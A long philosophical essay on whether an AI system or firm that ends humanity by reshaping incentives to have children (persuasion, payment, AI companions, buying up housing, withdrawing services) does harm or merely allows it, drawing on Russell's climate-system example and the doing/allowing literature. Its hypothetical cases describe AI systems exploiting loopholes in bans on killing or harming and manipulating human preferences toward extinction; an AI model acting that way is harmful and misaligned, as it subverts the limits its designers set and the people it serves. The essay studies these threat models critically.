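# Whether ending humanity by changing incentives to have children counts as doing or allowing harm

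## The question and seven test cases

In 2019 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described on BBC Radio 4 how an AI system might end humanity without killing anyone. He imagined a very intelligent climate control system whose job is to return carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level, and which finds that the easiest method is to get rid of all human beings. If its designers forbade it to kill, the journalist Sarah Wells reported in *Could asking A.I. the wrong question lead to humanity’s downfall?*, the system might suggest that people have fewer children, or convince them to, until eventually no humans were left.

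Russell was making a point about engineering. The BBC's *AI could become 'an enemy of the human race' warns expert* reported his worry about AI that is "too competent" at objectives people have not thought through. He used the same climate system, without the ban on killing, in a newspaper article reprinted in The Lowdown Blog's *Stuart Russell reports in the New York Times* (2019). The ban matters because it seems to fix the system. Russell went through a series of such fixes in a later interview, the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022). A system told to fix the acidity of the oceans uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, so its designers protect the oxygen. Then a side effect poisons the fish, so they protect the fish, and then they have to consider the seaweed. Each prohibition rules out one bad way of reaching the goal but leaves others available, and a ban on killing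 still allows the system to talk people out of having children.

Whether a broader ban would close that route is a question for moral philosophy. Suppose the designers had forbidden the system to do people serious harm. It is unclear whether the system would have broken that rule. Everyone in Russell's example stays alive and unhurt, and everyone decides for themselves about children. But there would have been another generation if the system had said nothing, and it spoke in order to prevent one. The outcome could be described as something the system did to humanity or as something humanity did to itself, and neither description is obviously wrong.

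The puzzle can arise even when no AI system has the goal of reducing the population. Iyad Rahwan, who heads the Center for Humans and Machines in Berlin, gave Prospect the example of an AI system with the task of selling more IVF, a fertility treatment. The system might learn to encourage people to put off having children, because some of them would later need IVF. Rahwan said that it would take a very villainous human to think of this, and that the people building the system would not even know it was happening.

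### Doing, allowing and enabling

To do harm is to bring it about through one's own conduct, as when someone pushes a swimmer's head under water and the swimmer drowns. To allow harm is to fail to prevent a harm that one could have prevented, as when someone on the bank has a life preserver but watches the swimmer drown. To enable harm is to remove a barrier to a harmful process already under way, where a barrier is anything that keeps such a process from reaching its victim. For example, a runaway cart is rolling towards a man, and someone kicks away a rock that would have stopped it. Philosophers disagree about whether kicking the rock away is a kind of doing, a kind of allowing, or something else.

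Many moral views make doing harm harder to justify than allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives an example from the philosopher Frances Kamm. You are driving five healthy people to hospital for anti-venom, because poisonous snakes will overrun the town in a few hours, and one healthy person is blocking the road. It seems wrong to run that person over, even to save five. But if one person were drowning in one place and five in another, and you could reach only one place in time, it would be permissible to save the five.

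Philippa Foot explained the difference between doing and allowing harm by distinguishing rights against interference from rights to help, and held that the former are generally stronger. Warren Quinn argued that they should be, because if others may injure a man whenever they stand to gain more than he stands to lose, his body belongs to the community rather than to him. Fiona Woollard added that people would not really own their bodies and belongings if these were always at the service of anyone in need, so people need some permission to allow harm as well as a constraint against doing it. Samuel Scheffler argued instead that holding yourself to any moral requirement already involves taking special responsibility for what you do, as opposed to what merely happens.

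Quinn's and Woollard's arguments depend on something that belongs to the victim. That is easy to identify when someone is holding a swimmer underwater, but much harder when the supposed victim is a contented adult whom a machine has talked out of having children.

Consequentialists, who judge conduct by its results, reject the asymmetry. James Rachels supported their view with a famous pair of cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bathtub. Jones enters the bathroom with the same plan, finds his cousin already unconscious under the water, and lets him die. Rachels saw no moral difference between the two men and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Shelly Kagan, who also rejects the asymmetry, objected that one pair of cases cannot settle the general question, because a factor may matter in some cases and not in others.

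Quinn's reply is the more useful one for extinction. He thought the distinction between doing and allowing harm affects what it takes to justify an act, but has little bearing on how bad the act is when it is unjustified. The police need less reason to enter your home than a stranger does, yet an unjustified police break-in is, if anything, worse than a stranger's. Similarly, someone who merely allows humanity to die out needs less justification than someone who brings it about, but acting without that justification may still be disgraceful.

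The agent may also be a machine, which complicates the question. Kamm points out that a machine can violate a victim's moral status just as a person can, so reasons based on the victim should apply to machines too. Reasons based on the agent's own point of view may not apply, since a machine may have no experiences and therefore no such point of view. For the people who design and use machines, Woollard thinks the answer depends partly on norms and conventions that do not exist yet.

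### Births and replacement

The total fertility rate is the number of children the average woman would have over her life at current birth rates. The replacement rate is the total fertility rate at which a population would stay the same size without migration. The Pew Research Center puts it at around 2.1 worldwide and notes that it is higher where more children die young.

World fertility has fallen from almost 5 children per woman in 1950 to 2.2, according to Our World in Data's *Which countries have fertility rates above or below the "replacement level"?*. The decline began long before a persuasive machine could have caused it. *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* (2026) reported that the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick concluded in August 2026 that humanity has probably dropped below replacement for the first time. They put the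 worldwide replacement rate closer to 2.20 than 2.1 to allow for higher mortality in poor countries. IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026) noted that the United Nations' central projection puts the drop below replacement two decades away.

Even with fertility below replacement, extinction would be a long way off. If fertility settled at half the replacement rate, each generation would be half the size of the one before, and it would take 33 generations for eight billion people to fall to one. That is about a thousand years, at thirty years per generation. With no births at all, humanity would die out in one long human lifetime.

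### The seven cases

The seven cases that follow are imaginary. In all of them births eventually stop, nobody dies any sooner than they otherwise would have, and the last people die of old age. The shaper is the developer, company or AI system that changes the conditions under which people decide about children, and a chooser is a person who decides under those conditions. (Bystander has no shaper, which is the point of it.)

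*Sterilant.* An AI system secretly releases a substance that makes everyone infertile. Nobody feels ill, and nobody finds out until it is too late to reverse it.

In the *Persuasion* case, Russell's climate system, which is barred from killing, convinces people to have fewer children until nobody has any.

*Companions.* A firm sells AI companions and entertainment that people come to prefer to family life. It foresees that people will stop having children and does not want this to happen, but it keeps selling them.

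*Payment.* An AI system pays adults a good income for as long as they stay childless. The terms are honest and anyone may refuse, but in time everyone accepts.

*Price.* An AI system lawfully buys up land and housing until it owns nearly all the places where a family could live. It will not sell at prices families can afford, and people give up on having children.

*Withdrawal.* For years, an operator has supplied childcare and fertility services that parents have come to rely on. The operator ends these services, and people stop having children.

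*Bystander.* Births fall to zero, and an AI system has no part in causing the decline. The system could help reverse it but does not.

Price follows a footnote in D'Alessandro's *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, in which the system buys up the resources that sustain civilisation in general.

### Acts, intentions and odds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several distinctions that people confuse with the one between doing and allowing, and three of them would each lead us to sort these cases differently.

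One is the difference between acting and not acting. People who do harm usually act, and people who allow it usually don't, but there are exceptions. In Foot's example, an actor spoils a performance by failing to turn up. In Jonathan Bennett's, a benefactor rings her attorney to cancel a direct debit, and a child who depended on the money starves. She has acted, yet it is natural to say that she let the child die. Both examples are disputed, and Quinn, for one, based his account of doing and allowing on action and inaction. Still, they are reason enough not to settle Withdrawal just because the operator had to sign an order, or Price just because all the system does at the end is decline to sell.

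The distinction between doing and allowing harm is also independent of intention. A driver who swerves to avoid a crowd and kills a woman has done harm without intending it. Someone who lets a child drown in order to inherit his fortune intends the death but only allows it. So the firm in Companions cannot show that it did no harm merely by showing that it never wanted the birth rate to fall. The fact that Russell's system aimed at zero humans does not prove that it did harm either. Even if events in the Bystander case met the system's goal, the system would still only have allowed them.

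Whether someone makes an outcome certain or only likely does not settle whether she does it or allows it. A poisoner who puts small doses in her victim's meals has killed if the victim dies, even if the victim had a 20% chance of surviving. The only person able to water a plant can guarantee its death by not watering it, but she still only allows it to die. Arguments, salaries and house prices all work by changing the odds that people will have children. No particular couple in Payment had to take the money, which may matter for other reasons, but this does not by itself mean that the payer merely allowed the outcome.

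Moral disapproval can distort the sorting too. In experiments by Fiery Cushman, Joshua Knobe and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, people's moral judgement of a behaviour affected whether they classed it as doing or allowing. A reader who finds the Companions case repellent may class it as doing harm for that reason, and then cite that classification as grounds for judging it wrong.

### The clear cases and the disputed ones

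Sterilant is a case of doing harm, because the substance acts on people's bodies and no decision of theirs comes between its release and their infertility. It would still be doing harm if the infertility were an unwanted side effect of a pesticide, or if the substance had had a one in five chance of failing. Bystander is a case of allowing harm, because births would have stopped in the same way if the system had never existed. If the system could have helped without any sacrifice, allowing the harm could be monstrous, but it would still be allowing rather than doing.

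The other five are in dispute, for somewhat different reasons. In Companions and Payment, the shaper gives people something they want. In Price, it buys only what owners were willing to sell and then uses its property as it likes, which owners are ordinarily entitled to do. Withdrawal resembles both the rock and the cancelled direct debit, which support opposite conclusions.

Persuasion raises a further difficulty, because someone whom the climate system has persuaded may sincerely thank it. Russell noticed the same problem with social media. He told the World Economic Forum that nudging people hundreds of times a day can change their beliefs and preferences a great deal, and that the people changed this way do not complain. They think that their new views are right and that they were deluded before. Russell said there was no good answer to whether one should act for the person as they were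 or as they have become. He did not think a flat ban on changing preferences could be the solution, since reading a newspaper also changes them.

In all five cases, the shaper's actions lead to an empty world only through other people's decisions. A defender of the shaper will point to those decisions, and a critic will answer that the shaper arranged the conditions in which people made them. Some advocates of a gentle replacement of humanity by AI would say that the shaper has done nothing that needs defending. The critic must also identify a harm before asking whether the shaper did or allowed it. That is hard in Payment, where the choosers are comfortable and free to change their minds, nothing in the case suggests that they are unhappy, and the children they might have had do not exist.

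## Who is harmed when people stop having children

A harm normally has a victim, and when births stop there are four possible victims: the children who were never conceived, the people who decided not to conceive them, living people whose work and hopes were based on the expectation that others would come after them, and humanity itself.

Whether any of them qualifies depends partly on what harm is. On the most familiar account, which is comparative, an event harms a person if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been, and the size of the harm is the difference. Molly Gardner (2014), in *A Defense of the Harm-Based Solution to the Non-Identity Problem*, describes a non-comparative rival, on which an event harms someone if it causes her to be in a bad state, whatever would have happened otherwise. The MIT OpenCourseWare handout *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative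 Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’* illustrates the rival's appeal with the case of Jimmy, who has a painful, untreatable condition that he could not have been born without. The condition does not leave him worse off than he would otherwise have been, because he would not otherwise have existed, but it still seems to harm him.

### The children nobody conceived

People who are never conceived are not harmed on either account. The comparative account requires two levels of well-being for the same person, and someone who never exists has no level of well-being, not even zero. The non-comparative account requires a person in a bad state, and no such person exists.

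This fits a view that many people hold about having children, which philosophers call the procreation asymmetry. If a child's life would be miserable, that is a strong reason not to create the child, but if it would be happy, its happiness is not a reason to create it. Jan Narveson put it as being in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. On this view, a couple who stop at two children do not wrong a third child they could have had.

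It is harder to explain why a child's misery should count against creating it if its happiness doesn't count in favour. The philosopher Johann Frick compares creating children to making promises. You have a reason not to make a promise you will break, but no reason to make promises just so that you can keep them. Similarly, Frick thinks we have reason to ensure that anyone who exists has a good life, and we comply with that just as well if nobody exists.

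If Frick is right, the shaper has wronged no possible person. The asymmetry may even favor the shaper too much, because some members of the next generation would have had wretched lives. If their misery counts and the happiness of the others does not, preventing the bad lives is a reason in favor of what the climate system in Persuasion did, and the loss of the happy lives is no reason against it. Defenders of the asymmetry therefore have to let happy lives offset miserable ones without letting them count as reasons on their own, and it isn't obvious how. David Benatar accepts the uncomfortable result and holds that coming into existence is always a net harm.

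By contrast, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) argue in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* that merely possible people can have claims to exist. They draw on Derek Parfit's suggestion that coming into existence can be good for someone without being better for her than never existing. One objection is that every couple who stop at two children would then be ignoring a great many claims. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that these claims need not be equivalent to those of people who already exist. This reply makes their view easier to accept, but it also leaves a weak basis for arguing that someone who changes the incentives to have children does any wrong that ordinary childless people haven't done on a smaller scale.

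### The people who chose

Suppose Ana, a customer in the Companions case, wants children at 25. If the firm had never existed, she would have had them, and her lifetime well-being would have been 80 on some scale. Instead she drifts into a life with an AI companion, has no children, and ends up at 82. If someone had shown her that life when she was 25, she would have turned it down.

On the comparative account, the firm has made Ana two points better off. But that figure depends on what well-being is. If it is contentment, 82 may be the right score for her life with the companion. If it is getting what you want, someone has to decide which of Ana's wants to use. Suppose that by her priorities at 25, a life with children rates 80 and her life with the companion rates 50. Then the firm has made her 30 points worse off. At 60, with priorities that the companion helped to form, she might rate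 her life with the companion at 82 and a life with children at 60, which would make her 22 points better off.

Judging harm by what people wanted before they were influenced counts too many of them as victims. A man who wanted to be a rock star at 18 and is a contented dentist at 40 was not harmed by whoever talked him into dental school. If he had been, almost any influence on anyone would be harmful, and a rule against harm would be impossible to follow. Judging by what people want afterward counts too few as victims. If Ana had become a parent, she would very likely have ranked parenthood first at 60. Whichever life she ends up living is better by the standards she then holds, so this test clears anyone whose influence on her was thorough enough. Russell had much the same worry about social media, that the people it has changed do not complain.

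Seana Shiffrin, whose work the MIT handout covers, defines a harm as a condition that puts a person's life or circumstances seriously at odds with her will, as chronic pain or paralysis does. This definition doesn't compare two lives, and Jimmy's condition meets it. Shiffrin also denies that a benefit cancels a harm. In her example, a rich man drops cubes of gold from a plane onto an island whose inhabitants are already comfortable, and one of the cubes breaks a man's arm. The gold is worth millions, and the injured man may be glad of it on balance, but the donor has still harmed him and cannot justify the harm by the overall benefit. On this view, Ana's two-point gain would not by itself justify what the firm did if it had put her life at odds with her will.

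It is not clear that the firm put anyone's life at odds with their will. The Sterilant system plainly did this to everyone who wanted a child, and the buyer in Price did it to couples who still want children but have no room for them. Payment is less clear, because people there can give up the income and have a child, but only while they are young enough. A woman who takes the money until she is 48 and then changes her mind has a life at odds with her will, though she knew the risk.

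At 60, Ana's life fits her will perfectly because the firm's product changed her will. Read literally, Shiffrin's account implies that she is unharmed, and the more completely her will changed, the clearer this implication is. A critic could answer that altering someone's will without her permission itself conflicts with the will she had. But then the complaint is about how the firm influenced Ana and whether her choice was voluntary, and her childlessness is no longer the harm.

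### Wants that adapt

Adaptive preferences are wants that change to fit people's circumstances. Jon Elster developed the idea in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum used it to argue against measuring welfare by satisfaction. A woman whose family denied her schooling or enough food may say she is content because she has learned not to want what she can't get.

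The literature on sour grapes fits Ana less well than one might expect. Elster's fox adapts to a lack of options, and Elster held that if I want to do something, and am free both to do it and not to do it, necessity cannot have shaped my want. Ana could have had children at any time in her twenties or thirties, and so could the people in Persuasion and Payment. The real case of sour grapes is Price, where a couple who can't find a home with a second bedroom decide that they never much wanted a family.

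Nussbaum's positive theory supports the same conclusion. Her list of central human capabilities includes choice in matters of reproduction, and she cares that people have the choice, whether or not they use it. Serene Khader, who has written about adaptive preferences in development work, counts a preference as adaptive only if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing. Calling Ana's preference adaptive in this sense would require claiming that nobody can flourish without children, and the many childless people who flourish are evidence against that.

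Some people who forgo children because of the changed incentives still want them, and they have a straightforward complaint. Others no longer want children. They may have a complaint about how their wants were changed, but it is hard to show that living without children harms them.

### People who were counting on a future

Samuel Scheffler's argument concerns living people in general, including those whose own wish for children never changed. *The Afterlife* (Scheffler 2012) uses "the afterlife" to mean the survival of other people after one's own death. Scheffler first imagined learning that you will live out a normal life but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. His second scenario, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, is one in which nobody has been born for 25 years. Infertility is the cleaner test because nobody dies early, and it is also very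 close to the seven cases here.

Scheffler conjectured that people in these worlds would stop valuing much of what they value now. There would be little point in starting a long search for a cure for cancer. Things that seem immediately rewarding might also lose their appeal. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare lists food, sex, art and the enjoyment of nature among the pleasures that fade in James's novel. In an extract published in Boston Review as *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler concluded that the imminent disappearance of the human race threatens our ability to lead "value-laden lives" far more than the prospect of our own deaths does. Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values* states an odd implication: in this respect, the future existence of strangers matters more to us than our own survival or that of the people we love.

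If Scheffler is right, there is a harm on the ordinary comparative account. Suppose that living without the prospect of a future generation lowers everyone's score by 10 points. Ana is then at 72 with the companion. If she alone had insisted on having children while everyone else stopped, she would have been at 70, so buying the companion still made her two points better off. But if the firm had never sold companions to anyone, births would have continued and she would have been at 80. Although each purchase makes the customer better off, the firm's business as a whole leaves every customer eight points worse off.

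The loss also affects people who never agreed to it, such as a 75-year-old who spent her career building a school, or parents who hoped for grandchildren. In Payment, every adult who might have had a child signed a contract with the system, but these people did not.

The conjecture is the weak point, because it is a guess about psychology and its most vivid illustration is a novel. People might find enough worthwhile things to do that don't depend on a future. The shaper may also change how people feel about the lack of a future. People persuaded by the climate system may think there should not be another generation, and they are unlikely to grieve its absence.

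Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that we should replace ourselves, without using force, with artificial creatures capable of better lives. He sees no reason why the last humans must feel anguish or loneliness, since they would have each other and their "artificial progeny" for company. Scheffler considered robots that would look after the last people but, according to Bioethics Today, did not think they would be enough. Unlike those caretakers, Shiller's artificial successors might advance a retired cancer researcher's work if they took it up, although a cure for cancer would be of little use to them.

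People who don't share Scheffler's outlook could also lose by extinction. He linked our dependence on the future to particular features of how we value things, such as the wish to conserve what we love. Michael Cholbi argues that someone without those features, who cares only about experiences and consequences, would have at least as much reason to hope that humanity continues. If people's lives go worse when their projects fail, extinction could harm even those who never feel the loss. D'Alessandro lists the frustration of our long-term plans among the reasons for resisting extinction, though he treats it as a non-moral reason that might hold even if extinction were morally right.

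### Extinction without a complaint

In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns (2017) worked out what follows if only living people can object. She used contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it could reasonably be rejected by someone. The grounds for rejection must be personal, meaning they concern how the principle would affect somebody.

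Finneron-Burns considers four things that might be wrong with extinction: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and involve various psychological traumas. She accepts only the last two as objections, because people who are never born cannot reject anything and the loss of civilisation is not in itself a burden on any particular person. So if extinction imposed nothing on living people against their will, she sees nothing that would make it wrong.

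That result strongly supports a humanity that decides to stop, but it supports the shaper less than it might appear to. The despair Scheffler describes would count as psychological trauma, and anyone who suffered it without having agreed to it could reject a principle that allowed the shaper to cause it. The system in Sterilant fails her test at once. The system in Persuasion passes only if the people it persuaded really chose for themselves and their choice burdened nobody else.

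James Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argued that humanity will end at some time whatever we do, and that from an impersonal standpoint it does not matter whether that happens sooner or later. Brooke Alan Trisel (2004), in *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts*, found the argument convincing, and Shiller relies on it. But Lenman thought the timing could matter from a "generation-centered perspective", that of people who want successors. Toby Handfield likewise thinks the main reasons for prolonging the species lie in the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects that impartial reasons will eventually favor hastening humanity's end, which would leave our descendants with a tragic conflict of duties.

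Even if Lenman's point is correct, it is a poor defence for the shaper, just as a burglar can't excuse himself by saying that somebody was bound to be burgled that night. Some generation has to be the last, but the people alive in the Companions case would not have been in it if the firm had sold something else.

### Humanity as the victim

The remaining candidate is humanity itself. In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) accepts that we have no reason to create happy people for the sake of their happiness. He argues that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and that the right response to something with final value is to sustain it. Language, rational thought, a sense of history and a capacity for art and science are among the things that make humanity special, in his view. Humanity's final value gives us a reason to keep it flourishing, which does not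 require making the population as large as possible.

Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, objects that Frick conflates the value of humanity with the value of humans. We can cherish the Great Sphinx without wanting more Sphinxes, but humans die, so humanity is more like a forest, which lasts only if someone keeps planting trees. If what we value is humans, and valuing them gives us no reason to make more, we could honour their value while letting the species die out. Frick told her that he does not intend this. The objection seems less damaging than she suggests, because Frick could answer it with her own comparison. Someone who values a forest has a reason to replace enough trees to keep it going, but no reason to cover the country with them.

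Finneron-Burns defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. By this definition, a virus that removed everyone's ability to reason would end humanity while leaving billions of people alive, and so might a dependence on technology that took away our intelligence. The Companions firm could therefore end humanity decades before its last customer died. She also thinks that replacing people with conscious machines would not preserve humanity, because it matters to us that humans are the ones who reason, create culture and flourish.

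None of this makes humanity itself a victim. A vandal who slashes a painting destroys something valuable, but the painting is no worse off, because nothing can go well or badly for a painting. Humanity's members have interests, but humanity probably has none of its own besides theirs. Finneron-Burns says that the good of humanity and the good of individual people can conflict, for instance if preventing climate change required great sacrifices from everyone alive. But we can describe this as a conflict between people's welfare and the value of something they belong to, without supposing that humanity would suffer.

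Bernard Williams offered another reason to resist. In his story, as D'Alessandro recounts it, benevolent, fair-minded aliens understand that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. Williams thought it would be right to resist them out of something like loyalty to humanity, even if the aliens were correct from an impartial point of view. Loyalty would give the people in Persuasion a reason to stop listening to the climate system, but it does not show that the system, which is not human and owes humanity no such loyalty, has harmed anyone.

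### Harm to the living, or a loss without a victim

In 2025 the philosopher Émile Torres sorted views about extinction by separating the process of going extinct from the condition of being extinct. On an equivalence view, extinction is bad only to the extent that going extinct involves suffering or early death. On a further-loss view, being extinct is also bad because the world would lack happiness, knowledge or art that it could have had. On a pro-extinction view, being extinct is better than our continuing to exist, though the process may be terrible.

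Torres, who leans towards equivalence, applied these views to a case much like Persuasion, in which an AI convinces everyone that birth is always a harm and humanity fades out over 120 years. Equivalence theorists would presumably have no objection if the AI's arguments were good and it coerced nobody. Most pro-extinctionists would be pleased. Further-loss theorists would call it a colossal tragedy, even if people went along willingly. In the nineteenth century, the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick wrote that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

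Further-loss theorists disagree about what the loss is. For Sidgwick it was happiness. Owen Clifton, in an abstract on Queen's University's website, points out that a large enough dystopia could contain more net happiness than a utopia, so the sum of happiness cannot explain why losing a utopian future would be so much worse. Frick appeals instead to a flourishing humanity, which avoids that problem. On both views, the loss is bad for reasons other than what happens to any person.

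If the never conceived are not victims, a critic of the shaper has two options. One is to point to living people who still wanted children, whose wants the shaper altered by illegitimate means, or whose lives lost their point when the future disappeared. The critic can then accuse the shaper of harm in the ordinary sense, but the accusation weakens as the shaper gets better at keeping everyone content. The other option is to say that the end of humanity is a terrible loss even though it harms no one. People's contentment is then no defence, but Quinn and Woollard explained the special wrongness of doing harm by appealing to what belongs to the victim, and this loss has no victim. An AI system whose only prohibition was against harming people could bring about such a loss without breaking that rule.

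## What the main tests of doing and allowing say

Philosophers can ask whether someone did or allowed an outcome before deciding whether the outcome is a harm. Woollard (2008), in *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences*, points out that the distinction also applies to good and neutral outcomes, although it may not matter morally in those cases. Each test can therefore classify the end of births as something the shaper brought about or let happen. The tests agree about Sterilant and Bystander but disagree about Persuasion, Companions and Payment, where other people's decisions come between the shaper's action and the result.

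### Would it have happened anyway?

On the simplest test, an agent allowed an outcome if it would still have occurred in the agent's absence, and otherwise did it. The shaper therefore ends births in Persuasion, Companions and Payment, just as it does in Sterilant, because there would have been another generation without the shaper. In Bystander, births would have stopped anyway, so the shaper only allows them to end.

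A lot depends on what "absent" means. Shelly Kagan considered a version of the test in which it means that the agent never existed. In his counterexample, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a prince wastes everything his father left him and has nothing to eat. His elder brother, who now has the throne, will not feed him, and the prince starves. If the elder brother had never existed, the prince would have become king himself and eaten well, so this version implies that the elder brother killed him, when he plainly only let him die. The same version could misclassify Bystander. Suppose a government installed this AI system instead of a competing one that would have reversed the fall in births. Births would then have recovered if the system had never existed, so the system would count as doing harm even though it only stood by. It is better to ask what would have happened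 if the system had been out of action at the time, which is roughly the version Alan Donagan proposed.

Bennett (1980), in *Morality and Consequences*, considered how many of the agent's options at the time would have led to the outcome. If most of them would have, the outcome happened because of something the agent did not do, but if only a few would have and he took one of them, it happened because of something he did. For example, someone who pushes a parked car over a cliff has to make one of a few specific movements. When someone fails to put a rock in front of a rolling car, the car would still have gone over the cliff if he had done almost anything else.

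"Most" is hard to define here because there are infinitely many ways to move, and one infinite set need not be smaller than another. Bennett's solution was to compare equally specific movements, such as those whose direction and speed are fixed to within the same margin. In one of his cases, John dooms a rolling car by kicking away the rock that would have stopped it. A few dozen fairly specific kinds of movement would dislodge the rock. Each has an equally specific near miss, such as the same kick aimed slightly to one side. The near misses take up as much of the range of possible movement as the successful kicks do, and the range also includes all the movements that look nothing like a kick. So the movements that doom the car are a small fraction of the total.

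The climate system in Persuasion has no body to move, but Bennett's test can be applied to the messages it could send, which are finite in number for any given length. Very few of them would have persuaded anyone not to have children, so by this test Persuasion is a case of doing. Companions and Payment are too, since most of the things a firm could build, or a wealthy system could spend money on, would not have changed the birth rate. In Bystander, only a few well-chosen actions would have helped, so by the same test the system allowed the outcome.

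In the usual counterexample to Bennett's test, Henry is in a sealed room full of fine metallic dust. If he keeps still for two minutes, some dust will settle, close an electric circuit and cause a disaster. Any movement would prevent this. Most people think that Henry would be letting the disaster happen by keeping still, but Bennett's test implies that he would be making it happen, because keeping still is the only option that leads to it. Bennett accepted this. None of the cases here depends on perfect stillness, but automation raises a related problem. If the contracts in Payment renew themselves every year, then by the tenth year almost anything the system does will leave them running. If we apply the test to what it does that year, it only lets births stay at zero. But it seems right to apply the test to the day it set up the scheme, when it brought this about, because it designed the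 scheme to run without its involvement.

### The rival who would have done it

The firm in Companions can argue in its defence that a competitor would have sold the same product if it had not. This defence succeeds by both of these tests, because births would have stopped without the firm, and they would have stopped whatever else the firm had done.

Frances Howard-Snyder gave a counterexample to the counterfactual test in the 2002 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. Franz, an SS officer, tortures someone to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his friend Hans would have tortured the victim in the same way at the same time. The test implies that Franz merely allowed the death, because it would have happened without him. But Franz obviously killed the victim, and Howard-Snyder adds that Hans's availability "in no way diminishes Franz's wrongdoing".

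She gave a second case against Bennett's test. Sassan is about to shoot Victor. Another assassin, Baxter, is watching from across the street and will shoot Victor himself if Sassan hesitates. Sassan could turn his gun on Baxter and considers it, but he shoots Victor. Most of the things Sassan could have done would have ended with Victor dead, so Bennett's test implies that he let Victor die, even though he shot and killed him.

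Bennett replied that the outcome we care about is that Victor died when he did, since nobody could have prevented him from dying eventually. This reply fits extinction fairly well, because humanity will end eventually too. If the competitor was five years behind, the firm ended births five years early. But Howard-Snyder could adjust her story so that Baxter's bullet would have killed Victor at exactly the same moment, and we can likewise suppose that the competitor was ready to launch in the same week as the firm. Describing the harm more narrowly, as childlessness caused by this firm in particular, doesn't help, because Woollard identifies harms by the condition they leave the victim in. On her view, a stab wound from Alan is the same harm as an identical wound from Bryan.

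Her survey *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* traces the mistake to the assumption that anyone who does or allows harm must make the difference to whether it occurs. If Baxter is behind a bulletproof shield, Victor will die whatever Sassan does, but Sassan still kills Victor if he shoots him.

The cases of Franz and Sassan therefore show that the presence of a competitor is no reason to reclassify what the firm did. If selling companions would bring about the end of births in a market with one firm, it also does so in a market with ten. However, the two cases don't show that selling companions is doing harm in the first place, because Franz and Sassan acted on their victims' bodies, whereas the firm made people an offer.

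They also raise a problem for the comparative account of harm. If a competitor would have sold Ana the same companion, the firm left her no worse off. But Franz's victim was no worse off than if Hans had acted instead, and nobody concludes that Franz did him no harm. To keep the comparative account, one would have to compare Ana's life with one in which nobody sold her a companion.

### Following the sequence

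In *Killing and Letting Die*, Foot looks at the sequence of events that led to a harm and asks who started it. A coroner identifies such a sequence when ruling on what someone died of. Foot's full account distinguishes four relations an agent can have to the sequence. An agent who initiates it, or sustains it when it would otherwise have stopped, does harm. An agent who enables it by removing a barrier, or forbears to prevent it, allows harm. The system in Sterilant initiates a sequence, and the one in Bystander forbears to prevent one.

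Sustaining matters because fertility was falling long before any of these shapers arrived. The firm in Companions might say that it merely let an existing decline continue. In a case from Woollard, a heavy rock is rolling down a tunnel towards a fork. One branch is empty and a man is trapped in the other. Jones pushes the rock down the branch where the man is. Jones did not set the rock rolling, and it might have crushed the man anyway, but Jones still brings about his death. Similarly, if a firm's sales count as a push, the firm could not excuse pushing a low birth rate down to zero by saying that the rate was already low.

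Warren Quinn objected to Foot with the case of a man who regularly stokes his elderly neighbour's furnace. When the man rushes off to save some friends, the furnace goes out and the neighbour dies of cold. The man allows this death, although it would be odd to say that his neighbour was already in danger before he left. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* answers that Foot should ask whether the sequence was "appropriately independent" of the agent, regardless of when it started. This cannot mean that the sequence would have run the same way whatever the agent did, because then the agent would have neither done nor allowed anything. Foot did not explain what else it might mean.

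Under Quinn's own test, an agent does harm if his most direct contribution to it is an action, and allows harm if it is an inaction. In some cases the action can be that of an object, such as a train he is riding. One contribution is less direct than another if it helps to explain the harm only by explaining the other. Suppose a mountain rescuer driving two injured men to hospital passes Charlie, who is trapped in the path of a boulder. Driving on helps to explain Charlie's death only because it explains why the rescuer did not free him, so the rescuer's most direct contribution is the failure to free him. If the boulder was blocking the road and the rescuer pushed it onto Charlie, his most direct contribution would be the push.

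Quinn's test handles Sassan correctly, since pulling a trigger is an action even if someone else is waiting. It also makes Persuasion, Companions and Payment cases of doing, because speaking, selling and paying are actions, and none matters only because it explains a failure to act. Bennett complained that Quinn never says what makes something an action, and that pushing a boulder could equally be described as not leaving it where it was. This is a fair complaint about the theory, but it hardly affects these cases.

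A more relevant worry is that Quinn's test may count too many cases as doing. A novelist whose gloomy book puts some readers off parenthood also contributes to their childlessness by an action, so the test implies that she brought it about. If that seems excessive, the reason is presumably that the readers made up their own minds, and Quinn's definition depends only on what the agent contributed.

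*Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (Blair 2015) reviews the book in which Woollard later developed Foot's approach. Woollard asks whether a chain of "substantial" facts runs from the agent's behaviour to the harm. A fact is substantial if it is positive, meaning that it is about what is the case, or if it is negative but contrary to what we normally presuppose. If someone pushes a car and it rolls over a cliff, killing the driver, each link is a positive fact, so the person who pushed did harm. If someone merely fails to put a rock in the car's path, the link is the absence of a rock, which is not unusual, so that person allowed harm. An absence of oxygen in a room is unusual, so someone who suffocates the occupant by sucking out the air has done harm. Woollard has a special rule for barriers that belong to the victim.

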